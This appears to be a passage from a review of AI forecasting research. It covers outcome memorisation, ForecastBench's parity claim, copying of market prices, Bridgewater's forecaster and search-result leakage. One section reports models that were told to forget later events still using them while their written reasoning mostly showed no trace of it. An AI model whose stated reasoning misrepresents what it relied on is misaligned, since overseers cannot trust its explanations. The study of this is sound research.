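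That pattern suggests the model memorized outcomes, but Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot establish this. A model also has the legitimate advantage of knowing more background to events near its cutoff. They therefore needed an outside reference, and for GPT-5.5 they used forecasts that related OpenAI models had made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage over these forecasts fell abruptly by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, which ordinary aging of its knowledge would not explain. When they compared DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.4 with models from other companies, they found no significant drop, but that test could easily miss effects smaller than about 0.08 to 0.11.

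### Why telling a model to forget does not work

If a model could ignore what it had learned after a given date, researchers could test it on decades of past events. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this by telling nine models to forecast 477 Metaculus questions using only knowledge from before 2023. Of these questions, 201 had settled before every model's knowledge cutoff and 276 settled after. If the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on both groups.

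The instruction closed only 48% of the gap. Metaculus users' forecasts from each question's first two weeks scored 0.232 on the older group and 0.243 on the newer one, so the older questions were not simply easier. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions, its best result, and 33% on politics and geopolitics, its worst. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily covered events is harder to suppress.

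Sometimes the failure was obvious. Asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% because the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified a new member, information it should not have used under the instruction. When it was asked whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025, the outcome was not in its training data, so it used the usual rate of about one signing a month and answered 67%. No country signed that month.

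About 98% of the models' written reasoning contained no reference to later events. Models trained specifically to reason made such references slightly less often than the others, yet their gap between old and new questions was larger, at 0.097 compared with 0.067. The instruction changes what a model writes more than what it can remember, so reading its explanation is not a reliable way to check whether it used its memory of later events.

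### Other kinds of leakage

Using only questions that settled after the cutoff removes most memorized outcomes, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several other ways for answers to leak. One is through the choice of questions. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a researcher includes the question in a 2025 backtest because it has settled. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a yes could not have been confirmed by 2025, and a model that knows the year of the test can infer that the answer is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set had this flaw, as did at least 10% in another. Researchers can avoid it by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

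Questions written afterward from news reports have a related problem, because news mostly covers things that happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on one such set of questions, without giving it any articles. It reached up to 80% accuracy on questions with four possible answers, where random guessing would get 25%.

Published cutoffs are also unreliable. GPT-4o's published cutoff was October 2023, but when a prompt gave its cutoff as November, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to November 15. The date may have been a guess, since the press had discussed the visit in October. For GPT-5.2, Nel lists a cutoff of October 2025, while Douven lists September 2024. A model's release date is a safer limit on its knowledge, as long as its developer does not add later facts to its system prompt.

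Finally, the training data may contain the market's own forecasts. People have been betting on some Manifold questions for years and explaining their reasoning in public, so a model can match an old price by remembering it. Such a model would look accurate without adding any information beyond the price.

### What stored knowledge is worth, and for how long

Douven's study is the only one of the three that compares models with prices from a matching date, and its models were clearly less accurate than the prices. None of the three tested whether combining a model's forecast with the price would improve on the price alone, but the scores suggest that any gain would be small. If Manifold's prices in September 2024 were typically wrong by 14 points (an error variance of 0.020), then GPT-5.4 Mini's Brier score, which was 0.124 higher than the prices', implies an error variance of about 0.144,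 or a typical error of 38 points. In that case, if the errors average zero and are uncorrelated, the best blend gives the model a weight of 12% and is typically wrong by 13.3 points instead of 14. If the errors have a correlation of 0.37 or more, the model should get no positive weight. Correcting the model's overconfidence before blending could make it more useful.

Meanwhile, the market keeps learning after the model has stopped. Douven's prices, all for the same 208 questions, show how quickly:

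| Date of the price | Questions already settled | Brier score of the price |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 27 | 0.204 |
| November 2024 | 44 | 0.165 |
| January 2025 | 92 | 0.142 |
| August 2025 | 156 | 0.132 |
| Each question's close | 208 | 0.098 |

A model that exactly matched the price in September 2024 would have been 0.039 behind by November and 0.062 behind by January. This period was unusually eventful, with an American presidential election, and part of the market's improvement comes from questions settling. But the loss is large compared with the edges that traders look for. At the average pace of September and October 2024, the market would have improved by 0.0025 in about four days, which equals the forecaster's whole advantage in the earlier example of a 41-cent contract.

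Zhang and Stadie found a similar decline with different questions. They asked five models, without search, about events that settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, and compared the answers with market prices and other crowd forecasts. Relative to the crowd, four of the five models did worse on the later half of the questions than on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. GPT-5.5's decline shrank from 0.061 to 0.008 when they excluded questions that settled before March 2026, so most of it may have come within three months of the model's cutoff. However, the 0.008 is uncertain by about 0.04 either way.

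A model's stored knowledge is out of date by the time anyone can trade on it, because developers release models months after their training data end. Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025, about five months after its estimated cutoff. A trader who relied on its memory alone would have been betting against prices that reflected about five more months of news.

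## ForecastBench: forecasts made with the market price in view

A model working from memory competes with traders who have read months of news published after its training data ends. ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters, largely removes that disadvantage. Entrants may search the web, and the organizers give many of them a recent market price along with the question. These entrants can score well by copying a good price, so a good score alone is little evidence that they can do the harder task of improving on it.

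### The questions and the price

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, publishes 500 questions every two weeks. All are about future events, so no model can have memorized the outcomes. Half are "dataset questions," which a program writes from templates and public data series. One was whether a measure of expected inflation would be higher a year later. The other half are "market questions" from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025.

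ForecastBench treats each platform's current probability as the market price, but only one of the four platforms, Polymarket, is a real-money exchange. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design, in which the organizers favored questions with a lot of activity and aimed to draw equally from every platform. A system that beats this market price has therefore, in large part, beaten play-money traders and polls of forecasters.

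The institute draws up each set of questions ten days before the forecasts are due and records the price at that moment. It needs the ten days to survey human forecasters in the rounds that include them. AI teams get the questions 24 hours before the deadline.

ForecastBench has two main leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard is for models on their own, without tools or the market price. On the tournament leaderboard, teams may use search, extra training or several models at once, and they see the ten-day-old market price.

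### What a forecaster earns by repeating the price

ForecastBench has to compare forecasters who answered different questions, some much harder than others. For market questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market price on the due date from the forecaster's squared error. Suppose the price was 70% and the event happened, giving the price a squared error of 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% has a squared error of 0.04 and a relative score of −0.05, where negative is better. If the price had been 95%, the question would count as easier, and the same forecast would score +0.0375. This relative score is Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's Alpha Score with the sign reversed.

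The leaderboard shows a friendlier number. It adds the market's average squared error over all settled market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, to the forecaster's average relative score. It then converts the sum with a formula from Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Perfect foresight gives 100, and answering 50% to everything gives 50.

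*The Copier Line*, a forum post by the pseudonymous "Dominus" (2026), used this formula to find the score of a forecaster who simply repeats the market price they saw. Across 3,175 settled questions, that price had a Brier score of 0.0843, and the price on the due date, ten days later, had a score of 0.0767. Repeating the older price therefore gives an average relative score of about +0.0076. Adding 0.0769 gives 0.0845, whose square root is 0.2907, so the Brier Index is 70.93.

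| Forecaster, August 2026 | Relative score | Plus 0.0769 | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi's best system | −0.0220 | 0.0549 | 76.6 |
| Median of the superforecasters | −0.0173 | 0.0596 | 75.6 |
| Repeats the due-date price | 0 | 0.0769 | 72.3 |
| Repeats the price shown | +0.0076 | 0.0845 | 70.9 |
| Always answers 50% | +0.1731 | 0.2500 | 50.0 |

According to Dominus, nobody could reach 72.3 by copying, because no participant saw the due-date price. That is too strong. A system with web access can look up the current price in the last 24 hours and submit that, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger point out in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

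The index also moves when the forecasts stay the same. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, but their index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August. Their relative score stayed at −0.0173. Harder questions had settled in the meantime, which raised the market's average error by 37%.

This affects comparisons drawn from the leaderboard. In April, the best AI system scored 75.8, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that its error on market questions was about 50% higher than the superforecasters' (0.059 against 0.039). With August's larger figure added back, the same two relative scores would give errors of about 0.079 and 0.060, and the AI's would be only a third higher. The difference, about 0.02 either way, is more meaningful. Repeating the due-date price would have scored 76.3 at the time, so the best AI system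 was still slightly behind the market.

### The parity finding of July 2026

Superforecasters are people with a long record of unusually accurate forecasts, whom the company Good Judgment certifies. ForecastBench uses the median forecast of 39 of them as its human standard. In October 2025, that median scored 0.081 on the two kinds of question combined, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). Bastani and colleagues extrapolated from the trend up to then that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a wide margin of error.

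It happened somewhat sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from the superforecasters. The best system was from Cassi AI, and the others were from xAI and Google DeepMind.

The evidence consists of p-values. A p-value is the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two forecasters were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI submissions, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. All are above 0.05, the usual cutoff for calling a difference real. But a high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally accurate, and with few settled questions even a substantial difference can go undetected.

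Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions alone, which no AI system had done before. The institute emphasized this result because market questions call for judgment about one-off events more often than dataset questions do. Dataset questions mostly require looking up numbers and working out how often something happens, which suits language models. An anonymous entry also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

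The institute cautioned that the superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. It also noted that the rankings could shift as more questions settled, and that many of the confidence intervals overlapped heavily, which fits parity better than an AI lead.

None of this shows whether any of the forecasters beat the market price, because two forecasters can be equally accurate and both be less accurate than the market.

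### 527 forecasters against the price

Dominus tested this directly in August, using 423,396 forecasts on settled market questions. There were 527 forecasters with at least 50 such questions each. To estimate how much luck could affect a forecaster's average, Dominus drew that forecaster's questions at random, with repeats, 2,000 times and recalculated the average each time. The confidence interval is the middle 95% of these averages.

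In total, 437 forecasters were significantly worse than the market price, with intervals entirely above zero, and only two were significantly better. Cassi's entry of May 10, 2026, had a relative score of −0.0220 (interval −0.0403 to −0.0055, p = 0.004), and the superforecaster median had a relative score of −0.0173 (interval −0.0354 to −0.0016, p = 0.017).

Two winners out of 527 are weak evidence, because testing so many forecasters is bound to turn up some lucky ones. If all 527 were as good as the price, about 13 would pass a test with a 2.5% false positive rate. Most were clearly worse than the price, so Dominus counted only the remaining 90. About two of those would pass by luck alone, which matches the number that did. If some of the 90 are slightly worse than the price, the expected number would be lower.

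The formal remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of all discoveries. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit. With 527 tests, the smallest must be below 0.05 / 527, or 0.000095, the second smallest below twice that, and so on. The largest p-value that meets its limit counts as a discovery, as does every smaller one.

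Cassi's p-value of 0.004 is about 42 times the first limit, so it would have passed only if at least 42 other forecasters had done as well against the price. After Cassi and the superforecasters, the next best p-value was 0.035, so no forecaster was significantly better than the price after the correction. Hundreds of forecasters had very small p-values for doing worse than the price, which made the limit for that test much easier to meet, and 442 were significantly worse.

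The test had little chance of finding a lone winner. With 2,000 random draws, the smallest p-value it can produce is about 0.0005, so even an excellent forecaster would have missed the first limit unless at least five others did equally well. The absence of winners is therefore weaker evidence about the forecasters' skill than it seems, although Cassi's p-value was much too high for more draws to have changed its result.

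The test that counted 442 losers used the due-date price, which reflects ten more days of news than the price the forecasters were given. Dominus describes the losers as worse than the price they were given, but a forecaster who copied that price exactly would still be expected to lose by 0.0076, and over thousands of questions that could count as significantly worse. The data go back to 2024, so many of the losers are old models that nobody would use for trading now.

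The published leaderboard gives a fairer count. Of its 273 entries, 204 (75%) scored no better than someone repeating the shown price, and 239 (88%) scored no better than someone repeating the due-date price. The other 34 beat both, though this count doesn't adjust for luck.

### Why Cassi and the superforecasters may be exceptions

The correction penalizes searching through many forecasters and reporting the best. It is unnecessary for someone who names a single forecaster in advance and tests only that one. Dominus argues that this exception applies to Cassi and the superforecasters, because the institute had named Cassi in its July post and Good Judgment had named the superforecasters in its reply, both weeks before the August test.

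The argument works well for the superforecasters. They were ForecastBench's human standard from the beginning, so nobody picked them for having beaten the price. The argument is much weaker for Cassi. The institute named Cassi because it already led the leaderboard, and many of the questions that put it there would have counted again in August. Choosing the leader and then testing it on the same results is the kind of search the correction is meant to penalize. A convincing test would use only questions that settled after July.

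The size of the advantages is another reason for caution. A forecaster's expected advantage over the price can't be larger than the price's own mean squared error as an estimate of the true chance. If Cassi's true advantage is 0.022, the price must typically be wrong by at least √0.022, or about 15 percentage points, and the superforecasters' 0.0173 would require about 13 points. Errors that large are possible on thinly traded play-money questions but would be surprising across a broad set of markets. The lower end of Cassi's interval, 0.0055, is easier to believe because it requires errors of only about 7 points.

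The superforecasters' result also comes from only 57 settled questions, on which they scored 0.0830 and the due-date price scored 0.1003. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that a test needs about 350 questions to have a good chance of detecting an advantage of 0.02. A small test that finds a significant advantage usually overestimates it, because only a large estimate would have been significant. Resampling questions one by one also treats them as unrelated, so the intervals understate the uncertainty if several questions depended on the same election or war.

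### The same models with and without the price

The institute runs its own standard models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Because nothing else changes, the difference in accuracy shows how much the price improves their forecasts.

Dominus compared 2,916 such pairs from 30 runs. Seeing the price raised the Brier Index by a median of about 16 points and helped in 29 of the 30 runs. The models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% to everything, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.93 by submitting the price unchanged.

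The gain was smaller in the first round, in July 2024. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, found that giving models the price lowered the Brier score by a median of 0.033 across 17 model families, with an improvement in every family. By comparison, the scores of 51.5 and 68.1 correspond to a difference of about 0.13 in Brier score. The price was more accurate than all 130 combinations of model and prompt in that round. The best combination was GPT-4o with the price in its prompt, and 14 of the top 15 included the price.

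A language model's forecasts may score worse than the price and still contain information that the price does not reflect. To check, Vaticinus Research fitted two statistical models to the settled questions. One predicted the outcome from the price alone, and the other from both the price and the language model's forecast. If the forecast contains new information, the second should give a higher probability to what happened. The measure of this improvement is the average increase in the logarithm of that probability.

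An extra variable always improves the fit a little, even if it is noise. With N questions, the expected improvement from noise is about 1 / (2N), so Vaticinus Research subtracted that amount. The adjustment is 0.002 for a model with 250 questions and 0.018 for a person who answered 28.

| | Gain in log probability | Increase in the probability given to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Standard models, 25 rounds from 2024 to 2026 | 0.0012 | 0.1% |
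| Individual superforecasters, July 2024 | 0.091 | 9.5% |

The superforecasters added a great deal, while the models added almost nothing. Newer models added no more than older ones, across a range from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 generations. The gap between superforecasters and models remained when both groups were scored on the same 56 questions (0.084 for the superforecasters and −0.003 for the models), but the confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.004 to 0.177, so the size of the human advantage is very uncertain. Part of that advantage may come from correcting known biases in prices, which would not require new information about the events.

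The models are at a greater disadvantage in this comparison than it seems, because most of the institute's standard runs give them no access to news. These runs show that stored knowledge adds almost nothing to a recent price, which fits Douven's results on Manifold. They are much weaker evidence about systems like Cassi's, which search for news.

Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems itself, also looked at systems entered by outside teams, many of which use search and other tools. Their average gain was 0.0040, more than three times that of the standard models. But the gain falls to about zero without their best round, so Vaticinus Research only hypothesizes that research adds information but larger models do not.

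### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment has been the most persistent critic of the parity finding. It sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial reason to doubt that AI systems have caught up. According to Hatch in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, it is also building its own AI forecasting tools.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* mainly objects that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with a fixed human result from July 2024. The institute confirmed to Hatch that the newer AI systems and the superforecasters have no questions in common. The comparison therefore depends entirely on the relative score, which assumes that beating the market by a given amount was as hard in 2024 as it is now. Today's prices may be harder to beat if traders have started using language models, or easier if the newer questions come from less active markets.

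Dominus checked part of this by asking whether the 2024 questions happened to suit the human forecasters. Adjusting for the mix of prices changed the humans' relative score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, but this adjustment cannot show whether markets have become better or worse. The gap between Cassi and the superforecasters is also 0.0047, while each of their confidence intervals is more than 0.03 wide. Good Judgment is right that ForecastBench has not shown AI systems to be better than superforecasters. But the objection does not affect the comparison with the price, because every forecaster is compared with the market on the same questions at the same time.

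Good Judgment also argues that the superforecasters worked under poor conditions. About eight people on average answered each question, largely alone and with little chance to revise, whereas its paying clients get at least 16 people who discuss and update their forecasts. A superforecasting team might therefore do better than ForecastBench suggests. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 results objected that comparing a single model with a crowd's median is unfair to the model, because the median is usually more accurate than the crowd's individual members. This objection applies less to Cassi, whose system combines the forecasts of several models.

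Good Judgment points out that some of the market questions are really dataset questions. The institute's own examples include whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. This weakens the claim that Cassi's lead shows judgment about novel events. It matters less for a comparison with the market price, since traders can also look up football statistics and temperature records.

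A live contest on identical questions would be better evidence than any of these adjustments. In July, the institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. On November 19, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July post as the evidence for parity on ForecastBench. Metaculus comes closest to such a contest, since bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions there. Good Judgment wrote in July that the professionals there had won every quarter "by a large margin," but that is out of date. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistically insignificant lead of 0.26 points per question.

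### How much copying explains

Good Judgment's most relevant objection to the idea of beating markets is that AI systems may be copying the price. Its evidence comes from the institute's own research, in which Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. The model gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. GPT-4.5 was the top-ranked model on market questions at the time, ahead of several newer ones.

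Such close copying is unusual. Of the 531 sets of forecasts Dominus examined, nine had a correlation with the price above 0.99, and 77 had one above 0.95. Some of the highest-ranked entries stay close to the market, and one was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of questions. But half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where an independent forecaster would often give nearly the same number.

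Copying the market price also can't explain the very top of the leaderboard. Repeating the shown price earns 70.9 and repeating the due-date price earns 72.3, while Cassi's system scored 76.6. To score that high without luck, the system must have departed from the price on some questions and been more accurate as a result.

Cassi, however, uses the market price. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe the system as it stood in January 2026. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and filters the results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces a probability. On market questions, if that probability differs a lot from the market price, a language model reviews it and may change it. The version with this review had a Brier score nearly 0.01 better than the version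 without it.

Cassi's score therefore reflects both its own research and the market price. If its lead over the price is real, the research adds information to the price, but that does not show that Cassi would be more accurate than the market without seeing the price. The superforecasters' result has the same limitation because they also saw the prices. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

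How much it matters that a system sees the market price depends on how its forecasts will be used. Stewart, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, was disappointed to learn how much of the top systems' performance might come from crowd forecasts, because he had hoped to use the systems on questions that no crowd had considered. A trader always has a market price and can use the system's disagreement with it as a signal. But trading on that signal must be profitable after fees on a real-money exchange, and ForecastBench's scores combine Polymarket with three platforms that have no real-money trading.

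## Bridgewater's forecaster on liquid markets

In November 2025, the investment firm Bridgewater published a test closer to a trader's problem than ForecastBench. It compared the forecasts of its system, the AIA Forecaster, with the prices of 322 contracts from a single prediction market. As mentioned earlier, the system was less accurate than the market price, but a blend of the two was more accurate than the price alone. The evidence for that improvement is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests.

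### From ten forecasts to one

According to *AIA Forecaster*, ten copies of a language model, by default OpenAI's o3, research each question separately. Each copy chooses its own search queries, reads the results, searches again if needed, and gives a probability with its reasons. The answers can differ widely, because one copy may miss an important article or start from the wrong base rate. On 498 ForecastBench questions, a single forecast had a Brier score of 0.1182, and the average of ten had a score of 0.1140.

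A supervising model then reads the ten explanations and looks for disagreements, such as two different base rates for the same event. It searches for facts that would settle them, proposes a new forecast, and rates its confidence that the new forecast is better. The system adopts the new forecast only if that confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the average. This brought the score to 0.1125. A supervisor that could not search, and only weighed the ten forecasts against each other, scored 0.1168, which is worse than the plain average, apparently because language models give outliers too much weight.

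The last step corrects for hedging. In one example, the model had to say whether César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. It estimated that the record had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week. It then worried about a record attempt at the Paris Olympic pool and a mistake on Wikipedia, and lowered its forecast from 98% to 97%. Bridgewater suspects that training on human feedback makes models this cautious. To undo it, the system replaces each probability p with

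p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a), where a = √3, or about 1.73

This correction raises 60% to 67% and 85% to 95%, and leaves 50% unchanged. It improved the average's score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The complete system also scored 0.1076, so it is unclear whether the supervisor adds anything once the correction is applied.

The correction makes a forecast worse when it is on the wrong side of 50%, and sometimes when it is on the right side. For example, moving 60% to 67% helps only if such events happen more than about 63% of the time. Also, not every system hedges. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that its GPT-4 system was already well calibrated and that standard corrections did not improve it. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 was overconfident at the low end, where events it gave about a 5% chance happened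 38% of the time. Bridgewater's formula would have lowered those forecasts to 0.6%.

### The test on 322 markets

The markets settled between April 2 and May 23, 2025, and covered politics, economics and technology, but not sports. Each had been open for at least a week and had traded at least 5,000 contracts. Bridgewater calls these markets liquid, but this threshold is low, since 5,000 one-dollar contracts pay out only $5,000. The system forecast each market on five dates, making 1,610 forecasts in total. For a market open longer than three months, the dates were 90, 60, 30, 7 and 1 days before the end.

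| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| o3 without the rest of the system | 0.132 |
| AIA Forecaster | 0.126 |
| Market price | 0.111 |
| Blend of 67% price and 33% AIA Forecaster | 0.106 |

The system was closer to the outcome than the price was on 77% of the forecasts. It still scored worse because its misses were larger.

Bridgewater looked for the blend with the lowest Brier score, and tested it on each forecast using weights fitted to the others. The gain of about 0.005 is large by the standards of this field. It depends on how much the system and the price disagree, as a simple identity shows. If w is the weight on the model,

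blend's score = (1 − w) × price's score + w × model's score − w(1 − w) × D

where D is the average squared difference between the model's forecast and the price. Unlike the earlier formula for blending, this one does not involve the unknown true chances. A small weight on the model helps whenever D is larger than the gap between the two scores. Here the gap is 0.015 and the published scores imply a D of about 0.043, so the system and the price typically differed by 21 percentage points.

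The five forecasts on each market share one outcome, so the 1,610 forecasts amount to fewer independent tests. Suppose a bill passes after the system forecast 70% on all five dates and the market price was 50% each time. The system gets credit five times for what may have been a single good judgment. If its advantage over the price on one date has a correlation of 0.5 with its advantage on another, the 1,610 forecasts are equivalent to about 1,610 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 537, independent ones. With a correlation of 1, they are equivalent to 322. The markets are also related to each other, because they all settled within about seven weeks, when news about American tariffs probably affected many of the contracts on politics and economics.

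The main result is the system's weight, which has a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 47%. If Bridgewater resampled the forecasts one at a time, a correlation of 0.5 would make the correct interval about 1.7 times as wide, and its lower end would reach zero. The system's deficit against the price is also uncertain, with a p-value of 0.057 even before any such adjustment.

### The easier ForecastBench questions

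On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, Bridgewater's system beat the price, with a Brier score of 0.075 against 0.097. The superforecasters scored 0.074. Their lead over the price had a p-value of 0.07, so the system's slightly smaller lead, for which Bridgewater gives no p-value, could also be luck. Many of the prices came from play-money traders and polls of forecasters, which made them easier to beat.

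The best blend of the system's forecast and the market price gave the system 87% of the weight. It scored 0.079, which was less accurate than the system alone at 0.075. Bridgewater concludes that the price added nothing to the system's forecasts on these questions. However, this version of the system already had the price in its prompt. Without the price, the system scored 0.085, so the price did add information, and the blend in effect counted it twice.

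### Fresh news against stored knowledge

Bridgewater also ran the system on markets that were still open, where no outcome could leak. On seven nights in August 2025, it forecast 250 markets a night, once with search and once without. Bridgewater left prices out of the prompts and blocked the main prediction market sites. By August 26, 64 markets had closed.

| | Brier score, 64 closed markets | Average squared distance from the price, 1,750 open markets |
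|---|---|---|
| With search | 0.100 | 0.052 |
| Without search | 0.361 | 0.091 |
| Market price | 0.111 | |

With search, the system was slightly more accurate than the market price, but 64 markets are too few to establish a difference. Without search, it scored 0.361, which corresponds to a typical miss of 60 points and is much worse than always answering 50%. The model's training data ended at least 14 months earlier, and these markets settled within days, so the answers depended mostly on news from after its cutoff. Knowing how such events usually turn out did not make up for the missing news, and it made the model confident in outdated answers.

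The closed markets probably exaggerate the benefit of search. They are a small group, and all settled soon after the forecasts, when recent news matters most. On the 1,750 open markets, search only reduced the typical distance between forecast and price from 30 points to 23. That distance is an indirect measure of accuracy, because a forecast far from the price may be right, but the open markets cover many more events.

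The ForecastBench market questions allow a comparison of news with prices:

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Price hidden | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| Price shown | 0.103 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096, so a model that saw the price but no news made worse forecasts than the price itself. Karger and colleagues had found that search did not help models on ForecastBench. Bridgewater argues that this was partly because those models were shown market prices, which already summarize the news. Its own results hardly support this explanation, since search improved the score by almost as much when the price was shown (0.028) as when it was hidden (0.031).

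Bridgewater's other explanation, that earlier searches were poor, is better supported. On the full set of 498 questions, the model scored 0.123 without search. With one search service and a fixed list of queries, its score barely improved, to 0.122. With a better service and the freedom to follow up on what it found, its score improved to 0.114. Tao and colleagues likewise found that switching between four commercial search services changed the score of Gemini 3.8 Flash by up to 0.043, while the best and worst of four models differed by only 0.027 on the same search results.

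### How added news can mislead

More news does not always make a forecast better. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models on 150 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, first with no news and then with up to ten news snippets published before each question opened. With news, GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance questions rose from 40% to 68%, but DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on entertainment questions fell from 68% to 40%, and Claude 3.7's accuracy on technology questions fell from 68% to 52%. Each subject had only 25 questions, so these are changes of four to seven questions.

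The models' explanations are more informative than the percentages. One question was whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on June 13. Without news, a model answered no, because little time was left and the index was close to a level it had struggled to pass. After reading about "record highs" and analysts' higher targets, it switched to yes and was wrong. On another question, headlines saying that tariffs on China were likely to rise led a model to forecast that they would pass 150% by the end of June, although no such policy had taken effect. A third question was whether applications to MATS, an academic program, would open in March. The search returned pages about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model answered as if the question were about truck exhibitors.

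A fact-checking supervisor like Bridgewater's might catch the mistake about the trucking show. Overreaction to headlines is harder to fix, and it could also limit how much information a model adds to the market price. Traders read the same headlines, and if they overreact too, the model's errors will resemble the market's.

### How search results give away the outcome

The test on 322 markets was a backtest, so the system had to search the web of 2025 as it stood before each outcome. Search services offer date filters, but these often fail. When Bridgewater searched for information about the fashion company Tapestry from before July 21, 2024, the results included the company's share price from July 2025, taken from a live display on an older page. A search for the chess player Arjun Erigaisi with the same date limit returned a Wikipedia page that mentioned his rating in December 2024.

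Bridgewater had a language model check 4,411 search results for later information, and it flagged 236. Staff then read 502 results and found 25 leaks, of which the model had flagged 16. It had also flagged 65 clean results. From these figures, Bridgewater estimates that about 1.65% of all results contained a leak.

That estimate is probably too low. The checker had flagged 16% of the results that staff read but only 5% of the full set. The sample therefore contained too many flagged results, which makes the checker look better at catching leaks than it is. Among the unflagged results in the sample, 9 of 421 had leaks. Applying that rate to the 4,175 unflagged results in the full set, and adding the real leaks among the flagged ones, gives an overall leak rate of about 3%.

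Bridgewater then tested how much the leaks could affect its score on ForecastBench. Removing every flagged result raised the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Setting the forecast to 50% on every question with at least five flags raised it to 0.1166. Bridgewater calls 0.1166 a worst case, but neither check covers the leaks that the model missed.

These bounds also do not apply to the 322 markets, which produced the main result. On those markets, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.108 and seemed to beat the price, but Bridgewater found that 17% of its news queries had returned information from after the forecast date, affecting 57% of the questions. The default model, o3, may have had far fewer leaks, but leaks that revealed the outcome in about 8% of its forecasts could produce the whole gain of 0.005. If such a leak led the system to give the correct outcome a probability of 100%,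 a blend with a third of the weight on the system would remove 55% of the price's squared error on that question. The live test is reassuring because it had no leaks and the system still did about as well as the price, but Bridgewater did not publish a blend for those markets.

Other audits found much more leakage. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched for pages on 393 settled Metaculus questions, using Google's filter for pages from before each question opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page gave the answer outright, compared with 55% using DuckDuckGo. Some pages had been updated without a change of date, and some old pages had a sidebar of recent headlines. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran gave away an answer because it ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

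El Lahib and colleagues then gave gpt-oss-120b different sets of these pages for 93 questions. It scored 0.108 with pages that contained strong leaks, 0.242 with pages that contained none, and 0.244 with no pages at all. Pages without leaks therefore barely helped in this test. That conflicts with Bridgewater's finding, but the conditions were unfavorable to search. The pages dated from before each question opened, when the least was known, and the researchers had picked questions for which a leak existed.

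Tao and colleagues avoided the problem by saving search results while the questions were still open. After the outcomes were known, they repeated some of the searches with date filters. The results from one service, Exa, virtually stated the outcome for 92% of 60 questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.080 with those results and 0.224 with the ones saved in advance. A backtest using Exa's filter would have made an ordinary forecaster look far better than the market.

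Even a page with the correct date and no later additions can leak information about later events, because search engines rank old pages by their relevance today. Paleka and colleagues searched for "October 7" among pages from before 2022 and got prominent results about conflict in the Middle East, although the date had no special link to that conflict until the Hamas attack of 2023. Checking each page for later facts would not detect this.

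### Other blends of model and price

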